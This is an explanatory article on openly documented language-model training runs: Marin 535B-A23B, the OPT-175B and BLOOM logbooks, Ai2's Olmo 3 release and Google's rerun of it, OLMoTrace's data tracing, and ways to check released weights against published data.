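# Publicly documented frontier training runs: what an open training process discloses and what it leaves out

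## What a training run is and what can be published about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that a developer sets by training the model. During training, software feeds the model an enormous collection of text, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the parameters after every batch so that the predictions improve a little. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and the largest use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for months. Most companies that carry out runs of that size publish the finished model or sell access to it, but do not disclose how they trained it. Since the early 2020s, a few developers have also published records of the training process, including their plans, measurements and failures.

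People in the field use "frontier" for runs near the largest scale anyone has reached. The fully documented runs are large, but smaller than the leading closed ones. A recent example is Marin 535B-A23B, which finished pretraining in November 2026. Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit organisation. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the run as the largest open and live training run in history, but even Open Athena says only that its scale "approaches the frontier".

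### From plan to release

A run starts with a plan that sets the size of the model, the amount of text it will process, the machines and the deadline. The Marin team had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips and a deadline in December. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), written by the engineer who led the design, divides the available time into about 25 days of preparation, 80 of training and 15 in reserve. The plan also sets the architecture, which is the arrangement of computations inside the model. Marin's is a mixture of experts. Each layer holds 384 alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing component picks eight of them for each piece of text, while two further experts process everything. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time, hence "535B-A23B". Models are built this way because the total can grow without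 a proportional rise in the computation for each piece of text (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*).

Nobody can afford to try a design several times at full size, so developers next run small trials. A scaling ladder is a series of models of increasing size that share one recipe. Developers use it to find faults and to forecast the large model's performance. Before the Marin launch, for instance, long trial runs that lacked one stabilising term became unstable, so Dial kept the term in the recipe. Ladders are also common outside the open projects. Microsoft AI (2026) lists them among the tests that every decision on its MAI-Thinking-1 model had to pass, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes two smaller models in the same family as rungs of a ladder. More unusually, Marin published a preregistered forecast of its large model's result, based on ladder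 runs 300 times smaller.

Developers prepare the data at the same time. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that recent open-weight models have trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The Marin pipeline that Held describes starts with 152 open datasets. The software converts them to one format, deletes duplicate documents and documents that contain the answers to standard tests, and sorts the rest by topic and quality. Finally, the developers decide how often to draw on each group. The resulting list of sources, with the share of training that comes from each, is called the data mixture. Marin trained more than a thousand small models to choose those shares.

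Pretraining is the long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. Its basic measurement is the loss, the average error of the predictions. If the model gave the token that actually came next the probability p, the error on that token is −ln p, and the loss over T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it).

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. The Marin run processed 46.1 million tokens per step, so 18 trillion tokens took about 390,000 steps. Dial's plot shows the loss at every logged step. The software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment, so that a hardware failure loses hours of work rather than the whole run.

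Runs of this length rarely go exactly as planned. Marin reports in its retrospective on an earlier 32-billion-parameter model that the team lowered the batch size because it lost some of its chips, then raised it again when it moved to others.

Midtraining continues the same next-token training on a more selective mixture, often with longer documents. Where it begins is a matter of convention. Heineman's (2026) slides from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, assign 99 percent of the training budget to pretraining and 1 percent to midtraining. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) that the planned split for Marin 535B was about 80 to 20, while Dial counts all 18 trillion tokens as pretraining. Anyone comparing "pretraining tokens" across developers has to check what each developer includes.

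After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes post-training as everything after the initial updates on the pretraining text. Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. Feuer's team made over 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, a smaller Marin model, and the ancestry of the version it released runs through 14 of them. Work that branches like this has to be recorded as a family tree, because a single curve cannot show which version came from which.

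Developers evaluate models throughout the process by running benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) on the trial models, on checkpoints during the run and on the candidates for release. They may release a model by uploading its parameters for anyone to download, or by offering paid access while the model stays on their own computers.

### The records a run leaves behind

Each of these steps produces documents or files that a developer could publish.

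| Record | Where it arises | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses and plans | Planning, trial runs | Compare the outcome with what the developer expected beforehand |
| Configuration (sizes, schedules, settings) | Planning, with changes during the run | Rebuild the design at a smaller size; estimate the computation |
| Code | Every step | Rerun a step and look for errors in it |
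| Training data | Data preparation | Search for a particular text; trace a behaviour back to documents |
| Data recipe | Data preparation | Reassemble the collection, as far as the sources still exist |
| Training log | All training stages | Find and date loss spikes, stoppages and interventions |
| Checkpoints | All training stages | Measure when an ability appeared or faded; continue training from that point |
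| Failed experiments | Mostly trial runs and post-training | Avoid repeating them; count the attempts behind a success |
| Internal discussion | Every step | Learn the reasons for a decision and the alternatives to it |
| Evaluations (questions, settings, answers) | Every step | Repeat the scoring; apply the same test to another model |

In practice, projects publish several of these together. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* is a public list of experiments. A typical entry links to the discussion thread and the plots of measurements, and gives a one-line conclusion, such as which tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) did best. The project's retrospective on its first 8-billion-parameter model explains more of the reasoning. For example, it records the lead engineer's worry that the evaluation losses were no longer improving much, a worry no one could recover from the finished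 parameters.

The records also differ in how far an outsider has to trust the developer. A reader who has only the log must trust the numbers the developer reported. Anyone with enough hardware can load and test a checkpoint, and with a series of checkpoints and the evaluation text, they can recompute points on the published curve. The most demanding check is to rerun part of the training, which is possible with the code and data together.

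### Open weights, fully open models and open development

A model has open weights if anyone can download its final parameters, which are also called weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, classifies Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models as open-weight. Users can run, modify and probe such a model, but they cannot inspect its training data and usually have little record of the training run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

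Heineman uses "fully open" for a model released with its weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, all the data, the code to reproduce it, and documentation. Lambert uses "open source" for much the same thing. He requires weights, training data and code, and his examples include Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, and Marin. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum, partly because Nvidia's Nemotron models come with much of their training data but not all of it. He classifies Meta's OPT as open weights even though Meta published the logbook of its training.

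Open development makes the work of building a model public. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, proposed widening "open" to include the entire scientific process behind a model. As Huxiu describes the procedure, a researcher opens a thread on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and states an experiment's aim and hypothesis before running it. The researcher then submits the exact settings as a proposed change to the public code, which outsiders can review. Once the experiment starts, its measurements appear on a public page, and the record stays up whether or not the experiment works. For the 535B run, Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, points readers to a GitHub thread with the architecture, data and predicted loss, a page of live plots, and a separate dashboard.

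So the first two terms describe what is released, and the third also covers when. A developer could work in private for a year and then release every file on one day, and the model would be fully open without any open development. The timing matters for evidence because someone who writes up a run afterwards already knows how it ended, and can leave out the forecast that missed or the nine settings that failed before the tenth. They can't leave out a time-stamped forecast as easily without anyone noticing if it was public before the run started. The drawback is that the record is scattered, unedited and sometimes embarrassing. Marin's own page includes "the mistakes" among the things it shares in real time.

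Whether Marin's data counts as fully open depends on the definition. The project lists its 152 sources in public code, with licences and, where possible, a fixed version of each, but it does not host copies. Held explains that this keeps the creators in control, so that if one of them withdraws a dataset, it is withdrawn from Marin too. He acknowledges that a later download may therefore lack some of the text that an earlier one had. One source, a large collection of program code called the Stack v3, regularly drops files whose authors have opted out. Marin thus falls short of Heineman's wording, "all the data", but meets a definition that accepts a data recipe, which is consistent with Lambert's classification. The second definition seems more useful, provided nobody takes "fully open" to mean "exactly repeatable". Kilaru and Hall stressed that Marin's software can retrieve any batch of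 training data and reproduce a run bit for bit, but an outsider can do this only by starting from the same prepared text. Questions are also most likely to arise about the withdrawn documents, for which an outsider has only a list entry and not the text.

A developer who streams a live loss curve but publishes no data has neither a fully open model nor an open development process. The curve shows whether training was stable and how fast it went, but not how good the model is, because loss depends on the text. Dial warns against comparing the curves of two earlier Marin runs because one mixture contained more program code, which is easier to predict and so gave a lower loss. Heineman gives a similar example, in which a newer Ai2 data mixture produced a worse loss than its predecessor on general web text but a better one on mathematics and code. Loss per token also depends on how long the tokens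 are, so the company Magic compares models by bits per byte of text in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026).

### Estimating the computation

Two published numbers are enough for an outsider to estimate how large a run was. The usual measure is the total count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To make a prediction, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another four. Magic uses the same product for its comparisons between models.

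For Marin 535B-A23B, the formula gives 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Huxiu's figure is 2.7 × 10^24. Part of the gap comes from the token count, which is 18 trillion in the title of the project's GitHub thread but 18.75 trillion in the announcement by Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Marin. The larger count raises the estimate to 2.6 × 10^24. The remaining gap of about 4 percent is well within the method's imprecision. The formula omits the operations that compare each token with earlier ones, which increase with document length. The 23 billion figure is also rounded, and Huxiu notes that not all developers count active parameters the same way.

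The approximation is close to the stated figures for the two earlier Marin runs that Dial describes. For 16 billion active parameters and 1 trillion tokens, it gives 0.96 × 10^23, against a stated figure of about 10^23. For 2 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, it gives 1.2 × 10^23, which matches the stated figure. Using a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active parameters would be a serious mistake. For the 535B model, it would give 5.8 × 10^25, about 23 times too much. The estimate also excludes trial runs, abandoned attempts and post-training, though Huxiu reports that Marin's scaling ladder added only about 1 percent.

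## OPT-175B and BLOOM: the first public logs of very large runs

In 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but did not release the parameters and instead sold access through an online interface. Over the next two years, two groups trained models of about the same size and published records of the work. Meta's researchers trained OPT-175B between November 2021 and January 2022 and released it in May 2022 with a 114-page logbook. BigScience, an international collaboration that grew out of the AI company Hugging Face and the French language-technology community, trained BLOOM between March and July 2022 and let anyone watch the loss curve during the run.

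BigScience had started publishing before either run began. Its code repository, *Research workshop on large language models*, includes a trial with 104 billion parameters and a short script for following the raw log, which the project copied to a public site every hour. That trial failed, as did Meta's first attempts, probably in part for the same reason.

### How Meta trained OPT-175B

Meta wanted to match GPT-3 closely enough for outsiders to study a model of that kind. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) followed most of GPT-3's settings and trained on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. The training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, but their mostly English dataset held about 180 billion, so the model saw some of the text more than once.

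Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, described the project at a workshop in December 2022, and Teague (2022) published unofficial minutes in *Has It Trained Yet?*. According to the minutes, five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruption, which left two months for preparation. The run actually lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. From that period, the speed of the chips and the total computation (4.3 × 10^23 FLOP), Glenn Lockwood estimates on his reference page *OPT-175B* that the run was making progress only 52 to 59 percent of the time.

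Hardware failures account for some of the loss. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines in two months. From the difference, they infer at least 70 further automatic restarts. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, took the faulty ones out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint.

The other recurring problem was divergence, in which the loss climbs and does not come back down. The main remedy was to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters. The plan was for the learning rate to rise over the first 2,000 steps and then decline steadily to a tenth of its peak. The paper also plots the "empirical" schedule, which includes the changes the engineers made during training.

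The engineers used two warning signs to choose a checkpoint. Before a divergence, the activations in the model's last layer tended to shoot up, and a quantity called the loss scale tended to collapse to zero. Meta's software did much of its arithmetic in FP16, a compact number format that can't hold values above 65,504 and rounds very small values to zero. To protect the small values, the software multiplied the loss by a large factor, the loss scale, before computing the adjustments to the parameters, and divided the factor out afterwards. It reduced the factor whenever a result overflowed, so a factor that kept shrinking meant that overflows kept happening. The engineers looked for restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and the activations in the last layer would go down afterwards.

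They made other changes mid-run. They lowered the cap on the size of a single update from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They replaced the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, with a simpler one, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale by hand sometimes rescued the run. They also moved to a newer version of Megatron, the Nvidia training software, which made the run more stable and faster.

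### From the false starts to run 12

The logbook numbers the attempts, and Teague's minutes follow them in order. The engineers made about ten false starts in the first month. They began with settings from another of their laboratory's models, then moved towards the ones OpenAI had reported for GPT-3, changing one or two at a time and often changing them back. They also found a bug in the code that divides each layer's arithmetic among several chips. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes that quote the logbook, the bug had made some of the earlier tuning runs worthless.

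Run 11 combined the team's best guesses and was the first attempt at a full run. The engineers soon had to stop and restart it. They lowered the cap on updates, tried a formula from a recent paper meant to improve stability, and replaced GeLU, one of the model's basic mathematical functions, with the simpler ReLU. They noticed the loss scale falling to zero and learned to hold a few chips in reserve for hardware failures. Based on the live curves, they eventually abandoned run 11 and started run 12 with a different configuration.

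The instabilities returned in run 12, often after the loss scale fell. The team tried the simpler optimizer during this run, then abandoned it. They also trained a 66-billion-parameter model, which was even less stable than the large one, so size alone cannot explain the instability. Run 12 eventually produced OPT-175B. One logbook entry quoted in the course notes reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". A node is one machine, and the number apparently identifies a restart within run 12.

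Another entry shows the pressure to keep the nodes running: "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." At that price, a team is unlikely to stop for a week to find out which of its last four changes worked. According to Teague's minutes, the engineers had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate.

### BLOOM, in public from the first day

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) first described the model, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2024. More than 1,200 people registered as participants in the BigScience project, which divided them into 30 working groups. The French state supplied the computing time on its Jean Zay supercomputer through a grant worth about €3 million, according to Hugging Face's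 *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*. The final run took 117 days on 384 A100 chips.

The failed 104-billion-parameter trial strongly influenced the BLOOM run. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that the engineers spent several months on a loss that kept diverging, and that returning to an earlier checkpoint usually just postponed the next failure. They had used FP16 on older chips. The A100 also supports BF16, a format of the same length that covers a far wider range of values with less precision, so in January 2022 they prepared to use that instead. The final run had one loss spike, and the model recovered from it quickly.

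Hugging Face concludes that nobody should train a very large model in FP16, and Meta's difficulties support that conclusion. Teague's minutes also describe Meta's failure to use BF16 as an oversight. But neither project tested the number format in isolation. Between the trial and the final run, BigScience also changed the chips, the model's size and the data, and it kept an extra stabilising layer that had helped in the trial. The paper says that BF16 may have made this layer unnecessary. The number format is the most likely explanation, but the two logs don't contain enough evidence to confirm it.

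The public could follow BLOOM's training as it happened. BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) contains uploads of curve data from 11 March 2022, the day training started. A project page from those months (BigScience, 2022) links to the curves and intermediate checkpoints and gives an address for questions. The engineers also kept "chronicles", a dated diary of problems and repairs.

In an example from 18 May 2022, the run froze while measuring the loss on held-out text, as it had before. The engineer who posts as stas00 (2022) explained the cause in a proposed change to the public code. This time, a diagnostic tool had recorded what every process was doing when the run froze. A colleague, Daniel Hesslow, used that record to trace the fault to the data loader, where processes could wait for each other forever. The cause was a known bug in PyTorch, the underlying software library, that its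 developers had supposedly fixed. The team worked around it by loading the held-out text without separate helper processes, which made training somewhat slower.

Hardware was a smaller problem for BigScience than for Meta. One or two chips failed in a typical week, spare machines took over automatically, and the software saved a checkpoint every three hours. The longest stoppages lasted five to ten hours and were caused by the loading bug and full disks. BigScience had fewer chips, which explains only part of the difference. Meta had at least 105 restarts in eight or nine weeks, or 12 to 13 a week per thousand chips, while BLOOM had roughly three to five chip failures a week per thousand. Restarts and chip failures aren't quite the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Meta's machines were less reliable.

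While BLOOM was training, other researchers published new estimates of how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. In response, BigScience added 25 billion tokens of repeated text to its planned single pass through 341 billion tokens.

### Who decided what went into ROOTS

BLOOM was trained on ROOTS, a collection of 498 datasets totaling 1.61 terabytes of text. BigScience put far more work into choosing the datasets than was usual at the time, and it wanted the people who wrote or owned the text to have some say. For OPT-175B, Meta had combined existing collections, including a large archive of Reddit conversations, and dropped some parts because they made small trial models unstable.

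The *BLOOM* paper describes how the project originally planned an international organisation in which the owners of text would make agreements with the institutions that store it. The project ran out of time to set this up fully, but it asked some providers, such as the newspaper *Le Monde*, for explicit permission. It also kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing, so that each could have its own rules and people could still trace where a document came from.

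Speakers of the languages made many of the choices about the data. The list of languages began with eight widely spoken ones, and any group of three or more fluent participants could add another if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing. Fluent speakers also set the thresholds for filtering out spam and garbled text in each language, because a rule that works for English may delete good text in Yoruba.

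These procedures did not apply equally to all the data. About 38 percent of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a collection of web pages copied in bulk, where no one could have asked every writer for permission. BigScience removed personal information such as social security numbers only from OSCAR, because it judged the privacy risk to be highest there. Outsiders could follow BLOOM's loss hour by hour, but they could not freely download all the text it was trained on. Respect for the data's owners meant that BigScience could publicly distribute only 223 of the 498 datasets, and researchers had to apply for the rest.

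### What the logs added to the papers

Neither a finished model nor the usual summary in a paper shows how often people had to intervene during training. The settings table in *OPT* lists a single peak learning rate for the 175-billion-parameter model, 1.2 × 10^-4, but copying that row would not reproduce Meta's run, which included changes made during training. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier publications generally left out such changes, probably because nobody could afford to test each one separately. Developers did share some of this knowledge. At the workshop where Zhang spoke, Aakanksha Chowdhery of Google explained that when the loss spiked in PaLM, a closed model with 540 billion parameters, her team restarted from before the spike and skipped a few batches of data. That advice is useful, but a log also records the remedies that failed and how many times people intervened.

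The logs also show that much of a project's carbon emissions can come from work outside the final training run. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the OPT-175B run emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that the total is about twice that when trial runs, smaller models and downtime are included. For BLOOM, the final run produced about 37 percent of the project's computing emissions.

The timing of publication favours BLOOM's record. Meta's engineers wrote their entries day by day, but Meta published the logbook about four months after the run had succeeded, and outsiders can't know whether it would have published the log of a failed run. BigScience published the log of its failed 104-billion-parameter trial. Anyone could also download BLOOM, under a licence that prohibits 13 kinds of use, whereas Meta gave the OPT-175B parameters only to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use.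 *GPT-Free* reports that Meta excluded military researchers and people working on surveillance.

Both records contain little of the reasoning behind decisions. According to the course notes, Meta's logbook often gives the purpose of an experiment, but most of the debates behind the decisions took place elsewhere. Similarly, the public note on BLOOM's repair of 18 May refers readers to a chat on Hugging Face's Slack, which requires membership, for the full discussion.

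Neither paper describes systematic safety testing during the run. Zhang and colleagues did test OPT-175B for bias and toxic language, and reported poor results. It produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or PaLM, and they called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". But they present these as tests of the trained model, and their account of the training covers only hardware, stability and loss. The *BLOOM* paper's account of engineering and training is similar. However, BigScience released checkpoints, so outsiders could run such tests themselves if they could store and load 329 gigabytes of parameters.

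### After 2022

Meta AI released its notes so that other researchers could build on them more easily, according to *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Few companies followed. *Resources* (2024), part of the online handbook ML Engineering by the BLOOM engineer Stas Bekman and Sam Foreman, listed every public training logbook they knew of in February 2024. It had six entries: two from BigScience and one each for OPT-175B, the Chinese model GLM-130B, a Hugging Face model that handles images as well as text, and Bloomberg's finance model, whose log was an appendix to its paper. None of Meta's Llama models was on the list.

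The practice continued mainly among non-profit and academic developers, who began to publish explanations alongside their loss curves. *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* gives the measurements from one of Ai2's early OLMo runs, with a note that the loss had spiked repeatedly, that the team had let the run continue because it always recovered, and that they attributed the spikes to an unlucky random starting point. A Marin report, *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, goes further than Meta's engineers could. When the loss began to rise late in a run, the team suspected a particular part of the model and tried a stabilising term in a short separate test before applying it to the main run. Ai2's Olmo 3 and Marin's live 535B run later extended this kind of record to much more of the work.

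## Olmo 3: publishing the whole record and repeating the run from it

Meta and BigScience published what happened during their runs, but neither released all of its training data, so nobody else could have trained the same model again. From 2023, several research groups tried to publish enough for others to repeat their runs. EleutherAI was first, early that year, with Pythia, a set of sixteen models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It released 154 checkpoints for each model and the exact order of the training data, so outsiders could work out which documents a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

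The LLM360 project released its first two models, with 7 billion parameters each, in December 2023. It also released training logs and argued that developers should routinely publish the whole training process. Ai2 followed with the first OLMo in February 2024. *OLMo* (2024) lists the training data, the training and evaluation code, detailed measurements from the runs, and the code and data for post-training. A separate paper, *Dolma* (2024), describes the corpus of three trillion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes later models in the series, with up to 32 billion parameters and up to 6 trillion training tokens.

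Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025. It is probably the best case for judging how useful a complete training record is, because another organisation has since used the record to train one of the models again.

### What Ai2 released

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model flow" for everything that goes into a model, including every stage, checkpoint and piece of data. The two models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, and both went through three stages before post-training.

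| Stage | Dataset | Tokens, 7B model | Tokens, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion | 100 billion in each of two parallel runs, then merged |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion | 100 billion |

The last of these stages trains the model on long documents, many of them scientific PDFs, so it can handle up to about 65,000 tokens at once. Ai2 then made several post-trained versions with a collection of datasets called Dolci. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. For both, Ai2 used supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. Ai2 made the RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

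For each of the three earlier stages, Ai2 published both the mix and the larger pool from which it drew the mix. Another team can use the pool to test a different selection, which the mix alone would not allow. The pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens. According to Heineman, Ai2 had already cut 255 billion web documents to 39 billion by filtering, and then to about 10 billion by removing duplicates. Ai2 hosts the prepared text itself, so a rerun does not depend on the original sources staying online.

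The release also includes the intermediate checkpoints, the training logs, and the code for data cleaning, training and evaluation. The logs and plots show where training departed from the plan. The 32B model's learning rate followed a schedule planned for 5.93 trillion tokens, but the team stopped at 5.5 trillion. For the 7B model, the team planned on 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half of the schedule to reach 5.93 trillion. Meta's settings table for OPT-175B left out changes like these.

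Ettinger and colleagues are also unusually specific about cost. The 32B Think model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Post-training took about nine of those days, partly because the team had to try several learning rates at each step and lost at least a day to unstable reinforcement learning runs. The $2.75 million excludes the research that produced the recipe, which Ai2 did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. It also excludes Olmo 3.1 Think, described in a 12 December update to Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3*. For that model, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips.

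The published numbers let readers calculate how much time the 32B run lost. At the stated speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 chip-hours. Pretraining took about 980,000, so crashes, restarts and other engineering problems used up roughly a fifth of the time. Lockwood estimated that OPT-175B lost more than 40 percent of its time.

Some of the published results are unflattering. Ai2 reserved a few benchmarks to run only after Olmo 3 was finished. On HumanEval, a programming test that Ai2 used during development, Olmo 3's 32B base model scores 65.8 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B scores 65.6. On LBPP, the only programming test among the reserved benchmarks, Olmo 3 scores 21.8 and Qwen scores 40.3. Models tend to do better on the benchmarks their developers used to choose training data than on others, and that may have happened here.

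Ettinger and colleagues give an example of how undisclosed training data can mislead researchers. Most public work on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight models whose earlier training data is secret. If that data contained the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise the model's score as much as rewards for correct answers do. A researcher would then credit reinforcement learning with an improvement that came from somewhere else. Anyone can search Olmo 3's earlier training data for the test questions, and Ai2 removed overlaps before training the RL-Zero models.

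### Tracing an answer to matching text

Ai2's public demonstration site can highlight phrases in an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, and show the documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built the tool, *OLMoTrace*, for the previous generation of models. The training data of that generation's 32B model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and the tool takes about 4.5 seconds to process an answer of average length.

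The tool is this fast because Ai2 sorted the text in advance. Its index, called a suffix array, covers every passage that starts at some position in the training data and runs to the end, and lists these passages in dictionary order. To find the longest match that begins at a given word of the answer, the tool looks up everything from that word onwards. That exact string almost never occurs in the training data, but one of the two passages on either side of where it would be listed must share the longest possible opening with it. One lookup for each starting word is therefore enough, and the lookups can run at the same time.

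The tool then has far too many matches, most of them trivial, so it discards any that sit inside a longer match or run across the end of a sentence. For each remaining match, it multiplies the frequencies of the individual tokens. It keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and these tend to be long and contain unusual words. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more, and merges overlapping matches. Finally, it ranks the documents with a standard search-engine formula that scores how many words they share with the question and answer.

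Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the documents the tool finds caused the model's answer. In one of their examples, an Olmo model solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210, and the tool found the same calculation in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples, in which case it would have written 210 even if Ai2 had deleted the matching document. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model without the document, or at least estimate what would have changed.

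OLMoTrace can also miss documents that shaped an answer but share no wording with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving only short fragments that many documents share. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, a rival method ranked the true source near the top more often than OLMoTrace did, by 30 to 45 percentage points. Ai2 promised in its Olmo 3 announcement that users can trace a model's behaviour to the data and training decisions that produced it, but word matching cannot fully do this.

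Other methods come closer, and they also depend on the open data. Influence functions use the gradients computed in training to estimate how much each training example affected a given output, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation for trillions of tokens. Researchers have had more success with narrower questions. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence on the model's ability to reason about social situations. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, traced unwanted behaviour to individual post-training examples and then tested fixes. If changing the examples changes the behaviour, that is much better evidence of a cause than a matching phrase.

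### Google trains the 7B model again

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, September 2026) reports that engineers at Google Cloud trained Olmo 3 7B again. They wanted to test MaxText, Google's training software, and needed an independent run to compare it with. Ai2 had trained the model on Nvidia chips with the PyTorch library, while Google used its own chips, known as TPUs, and another library, JAX.

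The engineers repeated the whole pretraining stage, about 5.93 trillion tokens in 1.41 million steps, and then midtraining. They had written recipes for the long-context stage and post-training but had not yet run them. During pretraining, the loss followed Ai2's published curve and matched it at the end.

At one point the new run seemed to be doing better than Ai2's on training loss, but tests on held-out text, which the model does not train on, showed that it had only memorised some of its training data. The engineers traced the problem to a bug in their data loader. Because training loss alone could mislead them, they also used held-out measures in the final comparison, and they report a match on both for the two stages they ran.

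They started from Ai2's own checkpoint at step 0, so the two models had the same random starting parameters. To see whether this mattered, they also trained from a different random start for about 50,000 steps, and the loss again stayed close to Ai2's curve, slightly below it. That was only 3.5 percent of the full run, too little to show that two complete runs from different starting points would end at the same loss.

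Google's engineers deliberately simplified the run by using one smooth learning-rate schedule, where Ai2 had joined two together, and by using the public data mix. The second simplification implies that Ai2's own 7B run used slightly different data, although Ettinger and colleagues describe the published mixes as the actual tokens used in training. The difference was evidently too small to affect the result, but outsiders learn about such differences only when somebody tries to repeat the work.

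Many of the other details were in Ai2's code. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, the instructions for reading the data, warns that the files have the extension of a common format but are raw lists of numbers, so software that relied on the extension would fail to read them properly. Training examples are 8,192 tokens long, and a document can continue from one example into the next. The loader also ignores any example in which a short phrase repeats too often. The MaxText instructions define this as 32 or more repetitions, whereas Amirkhanyan and colleagues write "more than 32". Because descriptions of a recipe differ in small ways like this, a rerun needs the code.

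Google's run also shows that the hardware can change a lot during training without affecting the result. At about step 1.05 million, the engineers lost three quarters of their chips and continued with the rest, keeping the total batch size the same. They moved to another generation of TPU for midtraining.

The rerun is strong evidence that Ai2's published recipe works and leaves out nothing important for the first two stages. It is less clear whether outsiders in general could do the same. Google designs its own chips and employs the people who write MaxText, and the post lists an "Ai2 Team" among its contributors. In October 2026, Ai2 cited the rerun as a demonstration that its open approach makes models reproducible, and that claim is fair for a team with those resources.

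### Checking the released weights

A successful rerun does not prove that the parameters Ai2 released came only from the published data. If Ai2 had added a few thousand secret documents to the trillions of tokens, Google's loss curve would still have matched. There is no reason to suspect Ai2 of this, but a regulator or a rival government would want to rule it out for a developer it did not trust.

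One way to connect the weights to the data is to rerun segments of the training. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains on the text that supposedly came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. For Olmo 3 32B, a segment of 1,000 steps contains about 8 billion tokens and would take about 1,100 H100-hours, or $2,300 at Ai2's price. Checking every segment would amount to repeating the entire run, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, so the checker has to sample. If a dishonest developer tampered with a fraction f of the segments and the checker reruns k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one bad segment is

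1 − (1 − f)^k.

If the developer altered a tenth of the segments, ten reruns have a 65 percent chance of detecting it, but the chance falls below 10 percent if only one segment in a hundred was altered.

An approach that takes less compute is to test the weights directly, without any training, for signs that the model trained on particular text. The usual sign is that the model predicts text from its training data more accurately than similar text it has never seen.

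### Why honest reruns differ

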